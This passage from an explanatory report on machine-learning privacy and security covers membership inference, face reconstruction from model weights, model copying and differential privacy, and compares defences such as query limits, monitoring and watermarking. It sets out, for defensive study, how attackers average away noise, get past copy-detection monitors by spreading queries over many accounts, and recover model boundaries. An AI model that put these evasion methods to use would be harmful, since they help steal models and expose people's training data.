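| PGD | 82.2 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 51.3 | 16.9 | 68.6 |
| TRADES | 80.0 | 45.2 | 17.9 | 49.0 | 19.7 | 60.2 |
| AWP | 82.6 | 45.9 | 10.6 | 54.4 | 23.9 | 39.9 |

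Adversarial training therefore still leaks more membership information under the stronger test. With PGD training, the attack found nearly three times as many CIFAR-10 members as with ordinary training, and twice as many on CIFAR-100. Most of the additional risk fell on typical pictures, such as an easily recognised raccoon, which an ordinary model can classify with little memorisation. An unusual picture of a camel was already easy to identify as a member, and adversarial training made little difference.

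AWP resisted adversarial samples better than PGD on both datasets and leaked much less. On CIFAR-10, the number of members found varied so much between AWP models that the small increase over ordinary training may be due to chance. AWP models also fitted their training pictures less closely, with 93.2 percent training accuracy against 99.2 percent for PGD. This is consistent with the Fashion-MNIST results and suggests that much of the leak comes from how closely a method fits the training set.

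The absolute figures probably overstate the danger to a deployed model. Jebreel (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that LiRA was less effective and its positive results less reliable against models trained to avoid overfitting. The adversarially trained PGD models were badly overfitted. Their accuracy was 17 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for CIFAR-10, and 48 points lower for CIFAR-100. But an owner can't assume that a robust model will avoid such gaps. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes the conflict as common to the robust training methods of the time but leaves open whether it is unavoidable. The AWP results suggest that at least a large part of it is avoidable.

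### Effects on reconstruction and copying

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied a leak other than membership inference by testing whether adversarial training makes it easier to reconstruct faces from a face recogniser's weights. They ran the same reconstructions through two classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of reconstructions that each classifier matched to the right person, for models trained on FaceScrub.

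| Face recogniser under attack | Ordinary judge | Adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82 | 46 |
| Adversarial training, smaller changes | 68 | 93 |
| Adversarial training, larger changes | 43 | 90 |

Adversarial training reduces the leak when measured by the ordinary judge but roughly doubles it when measured by the other. Each judge may give higher scores to reconstructions from models that recognise faces in the same way it does. A third measure, the distance between each reconstruction and the real photographs in a separate face-recognition network, is inconclusive. It was 0.81 for the ordinary model, 0.76 for the model trained with smaller changes and 0.85 for the one trained with larger changes. People would have to compare the pictures to decide which judge is right.

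There is clearer evidence that defences against reconstruction can weaken a model's resistance to adversarial samples. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied three such defences in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. A reduction of 1 percentage point in successful reconstructions went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack, depending on the size of the attack. They attribute this to the defences shifting the model towards patterns that predict identity but mean nothing to people. Such patterns are useless for reconstructing a recognisable face, and a small change to a picture can easily disrupt them.

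To test this explanation, Torp and colleagues trained a model to rely on these patterns. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84 to 6.5 percent, but the model became more vulnerable to adversarial samples. Smith and colleagues later found a similar but looser relationship across more defences. They also showed that some defences only appear to work. Against one, the standard attack succeeded in 10.5 percent of reconstructions, but this rose to 69.2 percent when they changed the attack's loss function and step size.

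Memorisation can also make membership easier to infer while making reconstruction harder. Torp and colleagues trained a network on faces with randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. It gave 99.6 percent of its training pictures their shuffled labels and labelled 0.1 percent of new pictures correctly. Reconstruction failed because the network had not learned what anyone looked like. But by the baseline formula, an attacker who knew the shuffled labels could infer membership with nearly 100 percent accuracy. A defence that passes a reconstruction test therefore needs a separate membership test.

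Adversarial training may also make a model easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) trained classifiers on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They queried them with unrelated pictures and trained copies on the confidence scores the classifiers returned. The table shows the copies' accuracy on house numbers, in percent.

| Target | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
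|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.2 | 71.7 | 84.3 |
| Best of eight adversarially trained targets | 65.4 | 78.1 | 86.8 |

The advantage of copying an adversarially trained target instead of the ordinary one shrank from 8 points to 2.5 as the number of queries grew, and at 50,000 queries one adversarially trained target was slightly harder to copy. Picking the best of eight results also exaggerates the difference. Still, nearly all the adversarially trained targets gave better copies at each query budget. Khaled and colleagues found that these copies also resisted adversarial samples better, so a competitor would gain some of the protection that the owner had trained into the target.

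The study retrained the model on a fixed set of adversarial samples made beforehand, so it is weaker evidence about the usual form of adversarial training, which makes new samples at every step. It is also weaker evidence about services that return only labels, because the attacker saw the model's confidence scores.

### Protecting training records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what training produces. Huang and colleagues give the definition for a randomised procedure M, which could calculate an average or train a classifier. Take any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any possible result t. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if

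Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ≤ e^ε

The probabilities come from random choices within the procedure, since the datasets are fixed. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.72.

A common method is to calculate the ordinary result and add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one record could change the result, divided by ε. In the earlier hospital example, the attacker knew four of five ejection fractions and queried the average to find the fifth. If values can range from 0 to 100, changing one patient's value can change the average by up to 20. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 20/0.1 = 200.

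If the fifth value is 35, the average is 54, and if it is 65, the average is 60. With noise on a scale of 200, no answer is more than e^(6/200), or about 1.03, times as likely under one value as under the other. The attacker can therefore learn almost nothing from a single answer about which value is right, however much computing power they have.

The attacker could repeat the question and average out the noise, and each answer adds to the total ε. A thousand answers at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 100, which is too high to give useful protection. The hospital therefore has to limit how many independently noisy answers it gives.

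If a safety classifier adds fresh noise to each answer, repeated queries can average the noise away. Owners can avoid this problem by adding the noise before releasing the model. Huang and colleagues describe a differentially private method for training a linear classifier that adds noise to the finished weights. For neural networks, owners usually limit each record's effect on every training step and add noise to each step. In both cases, someone who sends a million queries still learns only about the same fixed weights.

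A brute-force attacker might know every training record of a differentially private model except one. For each candidate for the missing record, the attacker would train the model many times to see which weights tend to result, then compare these with the real weights. If ε is small, the candidates produce nearly the same range of weights, so the attack usually fails.

According to Huang and colleagues, differential privacy protects a record even if the attacker chooses all the others. This matters because poisoning can greatly increase leakage from ordinary training. The guarantee is consistent with the earlier finding that poisoning still exposed secrets at privacy settings that left a language model usable, because a large ε permits considerable leakage.

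### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. A membership test sorts every possible trained model into "member" or "non-member" for a given record. Its true-positive rate is the probability of "member" when the model trained on the record, and its false-positive rate is the same probability when it did not. Differential privacy limits how far apart these two probabilities can be:

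true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Practical versions of the guarantee often include δ, a small allowance for results that break the e^ε limit. In Huang and colleagues' definition, δ is zero. The table shows the largest share of members that any test could find if δ is negligible.

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
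| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No limit | No limit | 30% |

With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula limits a test with 1 percent false positives to finding 2,981 percent of members, which is no limit at all because it exceeds 100 percent. A real attack may still fail against such a model, but the owner would have to rely on experiments instead of the guarantee.

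An owner can also use this limit to check a claimed ε by attacking the model, provided the test includes enough records. The attack on a distress classifier described earlier found 19 percent of members at a 5 percent false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack could have found more than 13.6 percent at that false-positive rate. If the true rates were 19 and 5 percent, the training method could not have satisfied differential privacy with ε below log(19/5), or about 1.34.

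### The accuracy cost of differential privacy

How much accuracy the noise removes depends heavily on the amount of data. In the five-patient example, noise on a scale of 200 makes the average useless. An average over all 14,203 patients in the Ehime heart study would need noise on a scale of only 100/(14,203 × 0.1), or about 0.07, because each patient affects the result much less. A national screening programme could therefore publish an accurate average under a privacy setting that would make a small clinic's average useless.

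Training a classifier with noise is harder than releasing one noisy average, because the noise affects many weights. Suppose noise changes the two-feature classifier's boundary from 3a + 4b = 10 to 3.3a + 3.6b = 10. The point (4, 2) remains positive, but (1, 1.8) becomes negative. Noise is most likely to change the classification of records near the boundary, which in a medical classifier often belong to the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

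The loss of accuracy can also be uneven across groups. Hayes cites work by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, who found that differential privacy often increased the average error, and did so much more for groups with few training records. Differential privacy limits each record's influence so that the model doesn't memorise an unusual patient, but this limit can also stop the model from learning about a rare kind of patient.

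Protecting individuals' data unavoidably sacrifices some accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe a result by Dinur and Nissim about a database of yes-or-no facts that answers questions such as "How many of these people have the condition?" If the error in the answers grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people (100 for a database of 10,000), an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database. Better methods can reduce unnecessary noise, but no method can answer unlimited questions accurately and still hide each person's data.

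### Secrets that differential privacy does not keep

Differential privacy protects individual training records, not the model's weights. Huang and colleagues publish the weights of their private linear classifier, since the guarantee holds whatever people later do with them. An attacker with query access could find the noisy boundary 3.3a + 3.6b = 10 by bisection as easily as the original boundary. Copying the model or searching for adversarial samples also works as it would without the noise, because both depend on how the released model behaves, not on how it would have behaved without one patient's record.

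It also does not hide facts that hold across a population. A private model could still reveal how a gene variant affects the safe dose of warfarin, as in the earlier example.

The protection also depends on what counts as one record. Suppose a face recogniser trains on ten photographs of one person and protects each photograph with ε = 1. Removing all ten could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To protect the person, the owner has to treat all ten photographs as one record, which requires more noise.

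### Making a model harder to copy

An owner who sells access to a model can't prevent customers from learning how it behaves, but can make copying slower or more expensive. The simplest measure is to limit queries. A limit of 1,000 a day would hardly delay someone copying a linear model with twelve features, which takes about 168 queries. An attacker who needed 50,000 queries to copy an image classifier would take 50 days, unless they used several accounts.

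Another defence is to return less information, either by rounding the target's confidences or by reporting only those of the most likely classes. *ES Attack* (2020) tests both on several image classifiers, and the table shows how accurate the attacker's copies were, in percent.

| Target's training data | Full confidences | Rounded confidences | Most likely classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
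| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 69.6 |
| MNIST | 92.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 90.4 | 90.0 | 91.1 |

Rounding made almost no difference on three datasets. Withholding the less likely classes reduced the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by 11 points but didn't help on either handwriting dataset. The MNIST copies were more accurate with both defences than without, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

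Some owners distort the confidence scores without changing which class scores highest, so customers still get the same label. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that this gives almost no protection against copying from hard labels, because the attacker needs only the predicted class. MemGuard failed against membership inference for the same reason. To interfere with an attacker who uses only labels, the owner has to return some wrong ones, which also harms honest customers.

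Monitoring is meant to detect copying from the pattern of queries. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that measures how far each new query is from earlier ones. The distances between ordinary customers' queries tend to follow a bell curve, while those between artificially generated queries often do not. In one test on a traffic-sign classifier, an attacker who adapted to the detector had to make about 47,800 queries instead of 6,680 to avoid detection. Monitoring can therefore force an attacker to make more queries even when it doesn't stop the attack.

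The *PRADA* detector works only against some kinds of model copying. *ES Attack* reports that it flagged none of 300,000 generated images, and describes it as too slow for commercial services. According to *D-ADD*, it is suited to detecting attacks that build variations on real examples, but not more general copying. The detector also needs an accurate model of normal use, which differs between services. A hospital's scans may closely resemble one another, while a public image service might receive almost anything.

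*D-ADD* assesses all the queries from an account together instead of one at a time. It may still miss an attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts, as Anthropic accused three companies of doing to copy Claude.

False alarms create more work for the model's owner. Suppose a service has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are copying its model. A detector that catches nine of the ten and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would also flag about 100 honest customers. The owner would need to investigate before blocking anyone.

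Monitoring is weakest against attacks that need few queries, because it works by comparing queries with one another. The membership baseline and OSLO each send one query per record, which leaves nothing to compare, and DHAttack sends a few dozen. A query limit low enough to stop these attacks would make most services useless, so the owner has to reduce leakage during training instead.

If copying succeeds, a watermark may help the owner prove it. Khaled and colleagues describe a method that changes the answers to at most 0.5 percent of queries, or up to 250 answers in 50,000. A copy trained on the answers tends to learn the changes, which the owner can later look for. The watermark doesn't prevent the copying, and honest customers also receive some of the altered answers.

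### Preventing exact weight recovery

Query limits are much more effective against exact weight recovery than against approximate copying. The complete attack on small networks described earlier used about 5.3 billion queries per network. It would take about 14,500 years at 1,000 queries a day, and more than 14 years at a million a day. Better attacks will probably need fewer queries, so owners should not assume these figures will hold.

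Restricting the inputs may be less disruptive. Accepting only standard image files would block the current attacks, and rounding numerical inputs to a sensible precision should have the same effect. Neither measure would inconvenience most customers. Returning only labels slows the attacks but doesn't stop them.

Adding randomness to the labels protects less than it seems to. If each answer near the boundary has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, an attacker can reduce the error rate to under 1 percent by taking the majority of five answers. If the service instead gives the same wrong answer every time, the attacker can treat the error as part of the boundary. Huang and colleagues considered random and misleading answers promising against evasion but knew of no proven defence.

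Changing how a network trains hasn't yet given reliable protection either, as the defeat of Train to Defend showed. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary and differential privacy adds noise to it, but neither prevents an attacker from measuring the resulting boundary.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Correct labels when an attacker makes small changes | Copying and membership inference, which often becomes easier | Slower training, and about 11 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100 with PGD |
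| Differential privacy with a small ε | Individual training records, even against unlimited queries | The weights, adversarial samples and facts about whole populations | Lower accuracy, especially with little data or for small groups |
| Defences against image reconstruction | Recognisable faces, if they withstand adapted attacks | Membership inference and copying | Greater vulnerability to adversarial samples |
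| Distorted confidences with unchanged labels | Little beyond the confidences themselves | Every attack that uses only labels | Less useful confidences |
| Returning only labels | Nothing completely, but copying and weight recovery take more queries | Membership inference, inversion and slower copying | Customers can't tell how certain an answer is |
| Query limits | Exact weights, and large models against fast copying | Linear models and attacks that need few queries | Inconvenience for heavy users |
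| Monitoring | Models against some large copying campaigns | Attacks with few or ordinary-looking queries | Computing time and false accusations |
| Watermarking | The owner's ability to prove copying | The copying itself | A small share of altered answers |
| Restricted input precision | Exact weights against current attacks | Approximate copying, membership inference and evasion | Little for image services, some lost precision elsewhere |
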